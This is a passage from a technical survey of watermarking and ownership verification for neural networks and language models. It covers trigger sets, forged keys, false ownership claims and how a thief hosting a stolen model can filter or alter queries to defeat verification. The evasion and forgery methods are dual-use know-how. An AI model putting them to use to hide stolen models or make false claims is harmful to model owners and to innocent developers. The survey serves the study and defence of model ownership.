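The embedding works well on small classifiers. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* reproduces results in which copies gave 92% to 99% of the false labels. In one extraction attack on a digit classifier, the copy learned every false label, and its accuracy fell from 95% to 79%. With a traffic-sign classifier, the copy learned 98% of the false labels and was as accurate as a copy made without DAWN, at about 61%.

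DAWN catches a thief who trains a model on the API's answers and then offers that model to the public through another API. Szyller and colleagues exclude thieves who keep the copy for private use, because nobody else can query it. DAWN also can't catch someone who steals the model file, because the file contains no mark. Szyller and colleagues assume that the thief doesn't know in advance what the right answers should be. A thief who can label pictures independently could spot some of the false labels, though one who could label most pictures would have less need to steal a model. Honest customers get false answers at the same rate as thieves, since the API can't tell them apart.

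### Secret prompts and marked reasoning in language models

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token. Trigger sets are easy to apply to language models. The owner writes secret prompts, pairs each with a chosen response, and fine-tunes the model until it gives those responses. An unrelated language model is very unlikely to produce a particular odd phrase by chance, whereas an unrelated classifier with ten classes matches a chosen label one time in ten.

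Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Echoes within the Reasoning*, distinguish fine-tuning from model editing. In model editing, the owner changes the model's weights directly to insert an invented fact, such as the birthplace of a nonexistent person, and later asks the suspect model about it. This is quicker than fine-tuning on a full set of prompts. Lu and colleagues argue that both methods are fragile. Fine-tuning on a few fixed prompts can harm the model's performance on complex tasks, and a thief can filter out prompts that look strange. An edited model may not give the invented fact if the question is worded differently. Both methods also put the mark in the final answer, where a changed word does the most harm.

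Their own scheme, BiCoT, uses the reasoning that many models write out before the final answer, known as the chain of thought. The mark is not in the wording. It is in the hidden states, the activations that the model calculates for each token, and the owner chooses a secret direction *v* in the space of these activations. Training pulls the hidden states of certain important tokens, called anchors, towards *v* and makes those of other tokens perpendicular to it:

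L = average over tokens of [ M·‖h − v‖² + (1 − M)·(h·v)² ]

Here *h* is the token's hidden state scaled to length 1, and *M* is 1 if the token is an anchor and 0 otherwise. In school mathematics problems the anchors are mostly digits, because the final answer depends most on them. In other subjects they might be logical connectives or programming symbols. Lu and colleagues add two more losses. One trains the model to solve the problems and is calculated after pushing the hidden states slightly further towards *v*. The other keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original.

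BiCoT's verifier sends ordinary questions instead of a trigger set and looks for small shifts in the probabilities of certain tokens sensitive to *v*. Like GradSigns, BiCoT embeds the mark through the model's internals, but a verifier can read it from outputs. Detection requires the API to return the probabilities of the most likely tokens, so it fails if a thief returns only text or hides the reasoning. Where probabilities were available, the verifier detected the mark in all four models Lu and colleagues tried, the largest with 14 billion weights.

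### What the mark costs in accuracy

Several trigger-based schemes have results on CIFAR-10. The 2018 comparison tested four of them on the same wide residual network with 20 triggers each.

| Scheme | Triggers | Accuracy without the mark | Accuracy with the mark | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract pictures | 100 | 93.42% | 93.81% | Adi and colleagues |
| BlackMarks | 50 | 92.09% | 92.19% | Chen and colleagues, 2019 |
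| Abstract pictures | 20 | 91.42% | 91.36% | Chen and colleagues, 2018 |
| Logo, noise and unrelated pictures (average) | 20 | 91.42% | 91.65% | Chen and colleagues, 2018 |
| DeepSigns, output layer | 20 | 91.42% | 92.03% | Chen and colleagues, 2018 |
| Frontier stitching | 20 | 91.42% | 77.0% | Chen and colleagues, 2018 |

The differences in accuracy are well under one percentage point, except for frontier stitching, the scheme of Le Merrer and colleagues. They are also small on larger tasks such as ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories. There, the watermark that uses abstract pictures lowered accuracy from 66.64% to 66.51%, and a 50-bit BlackMarks watermark lowered it from 56.39% to 56.36%.

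Le Merrer and colleagues had tested only handwritten digits, where embedding 100 triggers lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on average in the worst of three networks. The 2018 comparison attributes the 14-point drop on CIFAR-10 to fine-tuning on the 20 triggers alone, while the other schemes mix in ordinary pictures. That is plausible, since BlackMarks also uses inputs near the decision boundary but mixes in ordinary pictures and loses no accuracy. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning on the triggers alone did not lower accuracy on an ImageNet network. Chen and colleagues, who ran the comparison, also developed DeepSigns, one of the competing schemes, and wrote their own versions of the others.

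Entangling the triggers lowers accuracy more. Jia and colleagues report an average loss of 0.81 points, but about two thirds of the total loss comes from a single network for pictures of clothing, which lost 3.3 points. They compared against networks that already had an ordinary trigger set, so these losses are in addition to any caused by the ordinary mark. The loss from DAWN is easy to predict, because falsifying 0.5% of the answers can lower accuracy by at most 0.5 points. Szyller and colleagues report losses of 0.03% to 0.5%.

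On 15 language benchmarks, the model marked with BiCoT did better than the original on nine and worse on six. The changes ranged from a loss of 5.4 points on judging whether sentences are grammatical to a gain of 6.1 points on recognising paraphrases. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the score fell from 73.2% to 72.4%. Scores did not fall on average, but the model's ordinary answers clearly changed.

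### Why the answers have to change somewhere

Every black-box watermark, including GradSigns, has to change the network's output on at least one input that the owner knows. Otherwise, a verifier who can only query the model could not tell the marked model from the unmarked one.

A watermark can add very little error. Adi and colleagues show that if a network is wrong on a share ε of ordinary inputs, adding *n* wrong answers raises the total error to at most ε + n/|D|, where |D| is the number of possible inputs. Even a small colour picture has 3,072 values, which makes |D| so large that 100 triggers add almost nothing to the error. This calculation assumes that the network's answers change only on the triggers. Training does not guarantee that, because it adjusts weights that the network also uses for ordinary inputs, and it can change the answers to inputs that resemble the triggers.

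BlackMarks shows one such side effect, though a beneficial one. The owner trains the network on adversarial pictures with correct labels, which is also a known defence against adversarial attacks. The marked digit classifier got 77% of newly made adversarial pictures right, compared with 59% for the unmarked one, so the training also changed its answers to pictures other than the 50 triggers.

Jia and colleagues argue that a network learns the triggers separately from its main task, which is why a trigger set reduces accuracy only slightly and why a copy of the network can lose the watermark. Their own method gives up some accuracy to make the network learn the two together. When they trained many networks with different settings on the clothing pictures, each further gain in accuracy weakened the watermark more than the last.

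Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-lossless Black-box Model Watermarking*, object that no theory guarantees that training a mark into a network will preserve its performance on its main task. They instead put the mark in a separate program beside the model. The program checks every incoming query for a code that only someone with the owner's secret key can produce. If the code is valid, the program adds the owner's details to the answer. Otherwise, it leaves the answer unchanged. An ordinary query has a negligible chance of containing a valid code, so customers' answers are almost never affected. This method can expose a company that resells access to the owner's API under another name. However, the network itself is unmarked, so the method cannot identify a stolen model if the thief takes only the weights or trains a copy on ordinary answers.

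## How matches become evidence, and how false claims arise

A verifier with the owner's key can count how many triggers a suspect model answers as the owner chose, or how many message bits are extracted correctly. The count is often partial, because copies can lose part of a mark and unrelated models match a few triggers by chance. The verifier therefore needs a decision threshold, the minimum number of matches needed to declare the mark present.

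### Testing against chance

The standard way to set the threshold is a hypothesis test. The verifier starts from the null hypothesis that the suspect model is independent of the owner's and matches only by chance. The verifier then calculates how often chance would give at least as many matches, and rejects the hypothesis if that probability is small enough. If there are *n* triggers or bits, and each matches with probability *p* independently of the others, the number of matches *X* follows the binomial distribution:

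P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from k to n

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick *i* items out of *n*, and the other two factors give the probability that exactly those items match.

To accuse an innocent model less than once in a million times, the verifier sets the threshold at the smallest *k* for which the sum is below 0.000001.

| | Trigger set | Message |
|---|---|---|
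| Number of items | 100 triggers | 256 bits |
| Chance of each match | 1/10 (ten equally likely classes) | 1/2 (a fair coin) |
| Average number of chance matches | 10 | 128 |
| One match too few | 27, probability 1.22 in a million | 166, probability 1.18 in a million |
| Threshold | 28, probability 0.35 in a million | 167, probability 0.62 in a million |

A copied model can stop giving the watermark response on 72 of the 100 triggers, and the test will still reject the hypothesis that it is independent of the original. The extracted message can have up to 89 wrong bits, a bit error rate of 35%, and still lead to the same result.

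A small trigger set can be enough if the copy still gives most of the trigger labels. Adi and colleagues choose the set's size with Hoeffding's inequality, a general upper bound on probabilities like the one above. By this bound, a verifier who accepts 10% wrong answers and wants the same one-in-a-million rate needs 11 triggers for a ten-class model.

The false-match rate applies to a single comparison. An owner who checks a million unrelated models, using a threshold that limits this rate to one in a million, should expect up to one false match on average, so a large search needs a stricter threshold.

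### When the formula holds

The calculation holds even though real classifiers don't answer at random, because only the key has to be random. Suppose an unmarked model calls every abstract picture a frog. If the owner drew each label at random from ten classes, each label has a one in ten chance of being "frog", and the number of matches still follows the formula exactly. The same is true of the projections of Uchida and colleagues. A random row of the key is as likely as its negative, so any fixed set of weights gives a positive projection half the time.

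The formula can fail when the owner does not draw the labels independently. If all the triggers carry the same logo and the same label, an unrelated model may put them all in one class. It would then match either all 100 triggers or none, and the chance of a perfect score could be as high as one in ten. The formula also fails if the triggers look like members of the chosen class, as with a handwritten 1 with the top stroke of a 7 added. In frontier stitching the chosen labels are the correct ones, so a good independent model will match many of them.

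For this reason, verifiers also set thresholds by testing real models. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways for a judge to do this. The judge can train several independent models and use their highest match rate, make several copies of a marked model and use their lowest match rate, or average the rates of both kinds. For abstract pictures on CIFAR-10, these methods gave thresholds of 10%, 48% and 29%. A low threshold risks implicating innocent developers, while a high one lets a thief escape by slightly damaging the mark. The average is close to the 28% from the binomial formula, although the judge calculates no probability.

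However, a few test models cannot show how rare an extreme result is. *ChainMarks* (Choi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates how often a particular model outputs each class and simulates the number of matches from those frequencies. If a class never appears during the estimation, the simulation would wrongly treat a match with it as impossible, so the method continues with random inputs to find out how long such a class takes to appear.

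### Forging a key for an existing model

The formula fails if someone chooses the key after seeing the model. In the earlier example with four weights, the key row (1, −1, 0, 1) gave a projection of 0.76, which is read as 1. A forger who wants a 0 can use (−1, 1, 0, −1), which gives −0.76. A forger can draw 256 random rows and flip the signs of any row whose projection has the wrong sign, producing a key that extracts any chosen 256-bit message from the unchanged model. Flipped rows are as likely as the originals, so the finished key looks like one drawn honestly.

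Fan, Ng and Chan (2019), in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, forged keys of this kind. They froze the weights of a model marked with Uchida's method, picked a new message, and trained a key until the model gave that message. All 256 bits matched after 50 seconds, about 2.5% of the time needed to train the model, and the forgery required no training images. The forged key still matched every bit after they fine-tuned the model for other tasks.

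They also forged trigger sets by assigning random labels to ordinary pictures and adjusting faint noise added to each picture until the frozen model gave the assigned label. This took 100 seconds, and the model gave all the forged labels and all the real ones. After fine-tuning for CIFAR-100, it still gave 27.8% of the forged labels and 25.0% of the real ones, so a thief's triggers can survive fine-tuning at least as well as the owner's.

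In an ambiguity attack, the owner and a forger both hold keys that match the same model. Fan and colleagues prove that forgery is always possible when the model's accuracy does not depend on the key. Embedding the mark more strongly does not help, as *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) also points out, because the forger does not need to damage the owner's mark.

A thief can also create ambiguity through piracy, which means training a second mark into the stolen model and so changing its weights. Adi and colleagues tested this by adding 100 new triggers to a marked network and then fine-tuning it. The network kept the original triggers but lost many of the new ones, probably because its owner had trained it with the original triggers from the start.

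The owner can also answer a pirate who adds a second mark by producing a copy with only the owner's mark. The pirate cannot produce a copy with only the new mark, because every version of the stolen model still contains the owner's. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* extends this defence to a pirate who subtracts the new mark from the stolen model and presents the result as the unmarked original. That supposed original still contains the owner's mark. The defence does not work against forgery, because a forged key also matches the owner's copy.

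### Registering the key in advance

Adi and colleagues require the key to exist before the model, so that a claimant can't fit a key to a model afterward. The owner uses a cryptographic commitment, a short code that combines a secret with a random string and fixes the secret without revealing it. The owner commits to each trigger picture and to its label, and publishes the codes somewhere that reliably records the date, such as a blockchain. In a dispute, the owner reveals the pictures, labels and random strings. The verifier checks them against the published codes, confirms that the labels are wrong for those pictures, and then runs the triggers through the suspect model.

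A dishonest verifier who sees the triggers could train the network to remove the watermark. The owner can embed several trigger sets and reveal a new one each time, but a network can hold only a limited number. Adi and colleagues therefore also describe a protocol based on a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the verifier that the committed triggers match without disclosing them.

Registration works just as well for white-box keys, since the owner can commit to a matrix as easily as to pictures. *From Bits to Beliefs* proposes registering a hash of a language model's watermark key with a timestamping service. The date also stops an owner from searching for a key that happens to fit someone else's model. If two claimants have valid keys, the one with the earlier date wins, and a forger who had to see the model first can't have the earlier date.

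Registration has to happen before the dispute, but Liu and colleagues found that most schemes did not require a dated commitment, and they knew of no existing model that had one. A forger could also register many random keys in the hope that one would match a future model, so a strict threshold is still necessary.

### Passports

Fan and colleagues proposed a remedy that does not depend on dates. Their proof requires the model's accuracy to be independent of the key, so they make the accuracy depend on it. Many networks multiply the output of each filter by a scale factor γ and add a shift β, both of which are ordinary trained numbers. Fan and colleagues instead calculate them from a secret *passport*, a set of arrays *P*:

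γ = average of (W ∗ Pγ), β = average of (W ∗ Pβ)

Here *W* holds the filters of the preceding layer, and ∗ means sliding the filters across the passport as if it were an image. Training adapts the filters to the owner's passport, and any other passport gives scales and shifts that do not suit the network. The signs of the scale factors also encode a message, one bit per filter, and a penalty keeps the factors away from zero.

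The owner can distribute the passport with the model, or keep it private and train the network to work with or without it. Either way, checking the passport requires access to the weights. Fan and colleagues suggest adding a trigger set so that the owner can make an initial check through an API.

On CIFAR-10, the small network AlexNet reached 90.9% accuracy with the right passport and about 10%, no better than guessing, with a random one. Forgers who had the training data and optimised the scale factors reached at most 84%. On the larger ResNet-18, they reached 70%, compared with 94.6% for the owner. Fan and colleagues would reject a claimant whose passport lowers accuracy by more than 3 points on AlexNet or 20 points on ResNet-18.

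Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Ambiguity Attack Against Passport-based DNN Intellectual Property Protection Schemes*, forged passports that meet this standard. Ordinary training rarely moves a scale factor across zero, because a filter with a scale near zero has almost no effect on the output, so training barely adjusts it. They added a small trainable block that calculates each new scale factor from all the old ones, which let signs change much more easily.

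With 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the forged scale factors gave 88.2% accuracy on AlexNet with five passport layers, against 88.9% for the owner's, and 80% of their signs differed from the owner's. On ResNet-18 with 18 passport layers, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 92.1%, and 47% of the signs differed. This 2.7-point loss is larger than the "less than 2%" in the forgery paper's abstract but far below the 20 points that Fan and colleagues allow. The largest loss was on a harder dataset, Caltech-256, where accuracy fell from 55.4% to 47.9%. Forgery also worked with images the owner had not used in training.

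The same technique can write a new message into a model marked with Uchida's method or DeepSigns. Chen and colleagues retrained the marked layer along with the added block, and the verifier read every bit of the new message. Accuracy fell by 0.34 points in one case and 0.15 in the other. If the owner had registered a key, neither these attacks nor the ones on passports would let the thief claim an earlier date.

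### Keys derived by hashing

NeuralMark, by Yao and colleagues, prevents forgery by not letting a forger choose the message freely. The owner draws a random key matrix *K* and computes the message from it with a hash function, b = H(K). The verifier accepts a claim only if enough bits match and the message is the hash of the key. Reversing the sign of a row would correct one bit with an ordinary key, but here it also changes the whole message unpredictably. A forger cannot find a suitable key by training either, because the hash function has no usable gradient. The owner can include a name or other identifier in the hash input to connect the mark to a person or company.

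The forger can still guess keys. Each new key gives a new message that matches about half the bits, so the binomial formula applies again. At the threshold of 167 matches out of 256, the forger needs about 1.6 million guesses on average, which is easy when each takes only a hash and a little arithmetic. A threshold strict enough for an honest claimant with one key is therefore far too low to stop a forger who can try millions.

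Yao and colleagues require 226 of the 256 bits (88.28%) to match and say that the probability of forging this many is below 2⁻¹²⁸. The formula gives about 2⁻¹²⁶ for 226 matches, and the verifier would need 227 to get below 2⁻¹²⁸. The difference doesn't matter in practice, since making 2¹²⁶ guesses is also infeasible.

In Yao and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, forged keys matched 100% of the bits for Uchida's scheme on both datasets, but 48.6% and 49.4% for NeuralMark. The comparison is limited because the forgers trained a key against Uchida's scheme but only tried ten random marks against NeuralMark. The evidence that NeuralMark resists forgery comes mainly from its hash function and strict threshold. A thief can still train a second, valid NeuralMark into the model. The scheme is designed to keep the owner's mark intact when this happens, but the owner may also need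 a registration date or a copy of the model that has only the owner's mark.

### False claims against models that do not exist yet

Recording when each key was made stops a forger who needs to see the model first. But Liu and colleagues showed that, for black-box marks, a dishonest accuser can prepare a key in advance and use it against models that other people train later. The attack works because an adversarial example made for one network often fools other networks trained for the same task.

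The accuser trains a model on data similar to what the future victim will use, plus a few more models for the same task. The accuser then slightly alters 100 ordinary pictures until all these models give the same wrong answer for each one, and registers the pictures and answers, with a date, as the trigger set. When another company later releases an independent model, it is likely to make many of the same mistakes, and the accuser presents the matches as evidence of theft. The accuser's own model also passes the check, as the rules require, because the accuser made the triggers to fool it.

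The table shows match rates when the accuser and the victim used different network designs and training images. The "average" threshold combines independent models and copies, and the "copies only" threshold is the strictest of the three described earlier.

| Task | Scheme | Average threshold | Copies-only threshold | Match rate of the false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Abstract pictures | 29.0% | 48.0% | 94.3% |
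| CIFAR-10 | Entangled triggers | 32.9% | 64.0% | 69.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | DAWN | 38.5% | 76.0% | 69.3% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | Abstract pictures | 23.5% | 32.0% | 72.6% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | Entangled triggers | 37.5% | 63.0% | 87.6% |
| Ten ImageNet classes | DAWN | 42.5% | 82.0% | 87.6% |

Every claim passed the average threshold. Liu and colleagues write that claims also passed the strictest threshold for all but one scheme, which is not in this table, but the DAWN claim on CIFAR-10 also failed to pass it. An accuser can succeed with a less accurate model than the victim's. On CIFAR-10, a model with 75% accuracy was enough to beat the average thresholds against a victim model with 86.3%. Making the triggers took less than 20 minutes, not counting the time to train the extra models.

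They also made a false claim against Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial service that detects facial features. They knew neither its design nor its training data. Rekognition gave the wrong answer they had prepared for 68.4% of the triggers, exceeding the strictest threshold for abstract pictures, 59%. But the task has only two possible answers, so chance would match half of the triggers. By the binomial formula, 68 or more matches out of 100 happen by chance about once in 5,000 tries, and a one-in-a-million threshold would be 74. A judge using that one-in-a-million standard would have dismissed the claim, but would have accepted it if the accuser had used 200 triggers and had the same match rate.

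Adi and colleagues proved that nobody can prepare a key for an unknown model, but their proof assumes that models answer at random on pictures outside the task and are rarely wrong on pictures within it. Accurate models are rarely wrong on typical pictures, but the accuser chooses pictures that models get wrong in predictable ways.

The same weakness affects fingerprints that identify a model without changing it. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes false-claim attacks on three methods that compare two models' outputs on test samples. After the attack, independent models appeared about as close to the accuser's model as real copies did, or closer.

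### Stopping false claims

The simplest countermeasure is for the judge to train several independent models and test the accuser's triggers on them. If those models also match, the triggers prove nothing. Liu and colleagues warn that a determined accuser could query the judge's models to craft triggers that don't match on them, and they suggest limiting the number of claims or charging for them. The judge could instead choose the triggers, but then every owner would have to contact the judge before releasing a model. This also does not suit DAWN, because its triggers come from customers' queries.

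Innocent developers could protect themselves by training their models to resist adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the false match rate from 94.3% to 32.5%, which is still above the 29% threshold for abstract pictures. It also lowered the model's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1% and took 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training.

Another approach is to generate the triggers with a hash function so that the accuser cannot design them. In ChainMarks, the owner picks a secret key and hashes it to get the first trigger, a picture that looks like random noise. Hashing that picture gives the next one, and so on. The labels come from the owner's digital signature, rewritten as a number with one digit for each trigger, in base 8 if the classifier has eight classes. Altering a picture to fool a model breaks the chain, so an accuser can use only the pictures that the hash function produces.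 Choi and colleagues designed the chain to guard against forged keys for existing models, but the same restriction should also prevent false claims prepared in advance.

An accuser could still try many keys, and networks might put most noise images in the same few classes. Because the labels are not redrawn for each test, matches may be more common than one in ten, so the threshold has to account for how the particular model classifies noise.

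Liu and colleagues did not test white-box marks. Their attack depends on independent networks giving similar answers, and there is no obvious reason for those networks to have similar weights in the same positions, because training starts from random numbers and the order of the filters is arbitrary. A white-box key registered before the suspect model existed should therefore match only about half of the message bits. One exception is a model fine-tuned from a public one. An accuser could fit a key to the public model, register the key, and later claim models derived from that model, since the forged keys of Fan and colleagues survived fine-tuning. The judge would have to check the key against the public model too, or require a message derived by hashing.

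## What verification requires and costs

The first half of the 2019 claim, that black-box marks are easier to verify, is based only on how hard it is to gain access to the suspect model. The verifier also has to compute the test, keep the watermark key secret, and deal with a suspect who obstructs the check. Access is easier with black-box marks, but white-box marks are better for the other three tasks once the verifier has the weights.

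### Computing the test

The verifier reads the 256-bit mark of Uchida and colleagues by multiplying 576 averaged weights by a 256 × 576 key matrix. This takes 147,456 multiplications, which a laptop can do in under a millisecond.

A black-box check with 100 trigger pictures needs far more arithmetic than the white-box test, although the suspect's server does it. In the same network, the marked layer applies its 36,864 weights at 32 × 32 positions of every picture. This takes about 38 million multiplications per picture, 256 times as many as the whole white-box test, and 100 pictures take 25,600 times as many. A graphics processor can still process 100 small pictures in well under a second. DeepSigns, which marks activations, needs about as much computation as a black-box check, because the verifier has to run the secret images (about 500 for CIFAR-10) through the network as far as the marked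 layer.

The number of queries depends on how much of the mark the copy has kept. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) points out that a single trigger cannot bring the false-match rate below one in 10,000, and gives a formula for the number needed:

N = 2(z₁ + z₂)² / d²

Here z₁ depends on the false-match rate the verifier accepts and z₂ on the accepted chance of missing a real copy. The effect size *d* is the difference between the suspect's match rate and an unmarked model's, in standard deviations. For a false-match rate of one in 10,000 and a 10% chance of missing a copy, the formula gives about 54/d² queries. If a copy gives the chosen answer for 90% of the triggers and an unmarked model for 10%, *d* is about 2.7 and eight queries are enough. If the copy's rate falls to 25%, the verifier needs about 330 queries.

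Language models need similar numbers of queries. *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) gives each copy of a model its own codeword, which the owner can verify from the weights or through an API. With 128 queries to an API that returned only text, the owner recovered the complete codeword in 234 of 240 tests. With 256 queries to an API that also returned the probabilities of the first token, the owner recovered it in 239. The unmarked models produced no false matches. In the text-only tests, the model always chose the most likely next token, which is the easiest case for a verifier. *VertMark* (2026) describes a scheme for language models specialised in fields such as medicine and law. It was tested with 50, 100 and 150 queries because commercial APIs charge for use, and the number made little difference to the match rate.

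So the white-box test is the cheaper one to run, and neither is expensive. What makes white-box verification costly is getting the weights.

### Getting access to the suspect model

Sometimes the suspect has published the weights, as in the Mistral leak. Even then, querying the model can be more convenient. Llama3-V was also an open model, but *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) reports that the people who exposed it compared the models' answers.

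A thief may also ship the model inside a phone app or a device, so every customer has a copy of the weights. The owner then has to extract them, which may be difficult if the thief has encrypted the file.

Otherwise the owner needs the suspect's cooperation, which is unlikely, or someone with the power to compel it. Some schemes still require access to the suspect's model, including *MeMark* (2026), which marks networks whose units build up a charge and then fire. The verifier has to run a secret input through the suspect's saved model and inspect the charge in selected units. A court or an auditor could order this, but would probably want some evidence first. A black-box match could provide that evidence, which is a good reason to embed both black-box and white-box marks, as Fan and colleagues suggested for passports.

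A suspect under such an order might hand over a different model from the one in use. The verifier can check by sending the same inputs to the disclosed model and the public service and comparing the answers. *Robust GNN Watermarking via Implicit Perception of Topological Invariants* (2025) recommends that an auditor call the result inconclusive if the parties dispute which model is under examination. It also recommends that claimants fix the detector, the threshold and any correction for multiple tests before anyone sees the suspect model, and that the auditor allow no retuning afterwards. A failed test does not rule out the claimant's ownership, and the auditor should weigh the watermark alongside training records, licences and release dates. These recommendations have no legal force.

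If the suspect keeps the model on a server and sells access to it, the verifier can reach it only through an API, unless a court orders more. Sometimes there is no API either, because a company could use a stolen classifier to sort its own documents, or publish a model's outputs without letting anyone query it. For models that generate images, the owner can put the mark in every output. Fei, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Wide Flat Minimum Watermarking for Robust Ownership Verification of GANs*, trained an image generator so that a separate decoder could read an invisible string of bits from any picture it made. The verifier can then collect pictures from social networks without querying the model. With a 100-bit string, one picture is enough if the decoder reads at least 74 bits correctly, for a false-match rate of about one in a million. Zhao and colleagues note that this approach works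 only for generative models. A classifier outputs a single label, which can't hold a hidden message.

### How a suspect can obstruct queries

According to *Ownership Verification of DNN Models Using White-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2025), a suspect who runs the API sees every query and may alter or block some of them. The suspect also controls the answers, and the simplest restriction is to return only a label. *DeepTracer* (2025) treats label-only access as normal for a black-box check and notes that it limits the verifier to statistical guarantees. GradSigns and BiCoT won't work with label-only access because they need probabilities, but a trigger set needs only labels. *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory* (2024) observes that most black-box schemes count label matches and proposes also using the list of the few most likely labels, where the API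 returns one.

Query fees and limits are a minor obstacle to a check with 100 triggers, which the verifier can spread over several days and accounts. They matter more for GradSigns, which needs many more queries.

The suspect can also alter inputs before they reach the model, for example by cropping or compressing pictures. This can spoil a trigger that depends on a small patch or on exact pixel values. *ComMark* therefore makes its triggers by compressing pictures to remove fine detail, so that the trigger covers the whole picture. During training, the owner applies ten kinds of alteration, including cropping, rotation and blurring, to both trigger pictures and ordinary ones. The triggers should then still work after the suspect alters them, and ordinary altered pictures should not set off the mark.

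Hitaj and Mancini (2018), in *Have You Stolen My Model?*, tested two other ways to obstruct verification with trigger sets of abstract pictures. In one, the suspect's service screens incoming pictures with a detector and gives suspicious ones a random label, which draws less attention than a refusal. Their detectors distinguished ordinary pictures from likely triggers with 93% to 96% accuracy. If the detectors misjudge both kinds equally often, the service also gives random labels to 4% to 7% of its honest customers' pictures, which noticeably reduces its quality. Triggers that look like ordinary pictures, such as ComMark's, would be harder to screen out.

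The other obstacle is an ensemble, a service that sends each query to several stolen models and returns the most common answer. Only one of the models gives the labels a particular owner chose for the triggers, so the others usually outvote it. Hitaj and Mancini trained seven classifiers of handwritten digits, each with its own ten triggers. When queried alone, each model returned the chosen labels for all its triggers. Behind the ensemble, an owner could confirm 25.5% of the triggers on average with seven models and 34% with three. For seven models that sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, the figure was about 15%, close to the one in seven expected if all the models disagree and the service picks an answer at random.

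They concluded that the owner could not claim the model with confidence. That is true of a check with ten triggers, since an innocent ten-class model matches three or more of them about 7% of the time, but much less true of a check with more triggers. The table uses the binomial test from the previous section, with a false-match rate of one in a million and the assumption that match rates stay the same for larger trigger sets.

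| Service | Triggers | Matches needed | Matches expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models, 10 classes | 100 | 28 | 34 |
| Seven models, 10 classes | 100 | 28 | 25 or 26 |
| Seven models, 10 classes | 200 | 44 | 51 |
| Seven models, 1,000 classes | 100 | 5 | 15 |

An ensemble defeats a verifier who requires nearly all triggers to match, but a verifier who tests whether there are more matches than chance would produce needs only a few hundred triggers. The same test makes a detector less effective at protecting the thief. With 1,000 classes, five matches are enough, and 4 to 7 of 100 triggers would get past a detector with the reported accuracy. To use an ensemble, the thief also needs several good models and the computing power to run all of them for every query.

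### Obstruction in language models

A service built on a language model adds more steps between the query and the answer. The operator usually places hidden instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's message. The service may also rephrase the question, add documents retrieved from a database, or filter inputs and outputs. The model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it assigns, so the same question can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. In tests of VertMark at different temperatures, the match rate fluctuated, but the owner could still verify the mark.

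Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures*, measured how much such changes weaken verification by queries. They tested naturally occurring fingerprints, so the results are only indirect evidence about watermarks. The suspect models were derived from six known ones by fine-tuning, merging with other models or reducing numerical precision, or were run with new system prompts, rephrased inputs or retrieved documents. Sampling was moderately random, at a temperature of 0.6. The table shows the share of derived models that each kind of method detected while wrongly flagging 3% of independent models, with ranges from the worst result to the best.

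| Access and method | Models that reason at length | Other language models |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (three methods) | 73–92% | 49–90% |
| Queries, methods for comparison | 33–76% | 37–74% |
| Queries, new method by Yang and colleagues | 89–93% | 54–100% |

Methods with weight access generally gave better results than the comparison methods that used queries. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports the same gap from an earlier benchmark and attributes it to the randomness of outputs. The new method nearly closes the gap using only the suspect's text. The owner sends the suspect ordinary questions, then calculates the probability of each token in the replies under the owner's model and several unrelated public models. If the pattern of probabilities is closest to that of the owner's model, the suspect is probably derived from it. These probabilities vary less between replies than the wording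 does, so much of the weakness of query access seems to come from comparing texts.

A determined thief can disrupt verification more than the random sampling in ordinary use does. Nasery and colleagues tested ten fingerprinting schemes, most of which plant secret prompts and replies or other marks, against a host who has the weights and knows the method but not the key. The host interfered with how the service handled queries and answers. For eight of the schemes, none of the owner's queries then produced a verifiable reply; for the other two, 6% and 35% did. Honest users' answers lost little quality. Many schemes failed because the verifier required a memorised reply word for word, or because the secret prompts did not look like anything a user would write.

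If the host's filters or sampling settings prevent every query from producing a match, extra queries cannot help the owner, so this is a more serious problem than an ensemble. The verifier can accept looser matches, such as a keyword anywhere in the reply. The host must then interfere more with ordinary answers to prevent a match, but accidental matches also become more likely. A white-box check avoids the problem because it examines the weights, which don't include the host's filters and sampling settings.

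### Exposing the key

Every black-box check reveals the triggers to the suspect and, if the model is marked, the labels chosen for them. The suspect may not notice 100 unusual pictures among millions of queries. But once the owner accuses the suspect publicly or shows the triggers in court, anyone who has the model can train it to stop responding to them. Hitaj and Mancini therefore consider trigger sets suitable for a single check before an honest judge but not for repeated public checks. Embedding several sets, as Adi and colleagues proposed, only postpones the problem, because the owner cannot add more to a copy that someone else already has.

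Xu and colleagues describe language-model triggers that follow a rule, such as a particular logical relation between two turns of a conversation. These triggers may last longer because the owner can write new prompts that fit the rule for every check. However, a suspect who works out the rule from a few examples has the whole key.

In a white-box check, a verifier with a copy of the weights can apply the key on their own computer without showing the suspect anything. The key is still at risk in a lawsuit, where the other side will want to examine the evidence. A thief who learns the projection matrix knows which changes to the weights would spoil the mark.

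The owner can give the key to a third party whom both sides trust. In the scheme of Zhao and colleagues, only the owner or such a party can use the program that generates the secret queries. This limits how many people know the key, but a single leak still destroys the mark's value as evidence. *PVMark* (2025), which deals with watermarks in generated text, raises the same concern about third-party detectors and uses a cryptographic proof instead of relying on their secrecy.

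### Proving a match without showing the key

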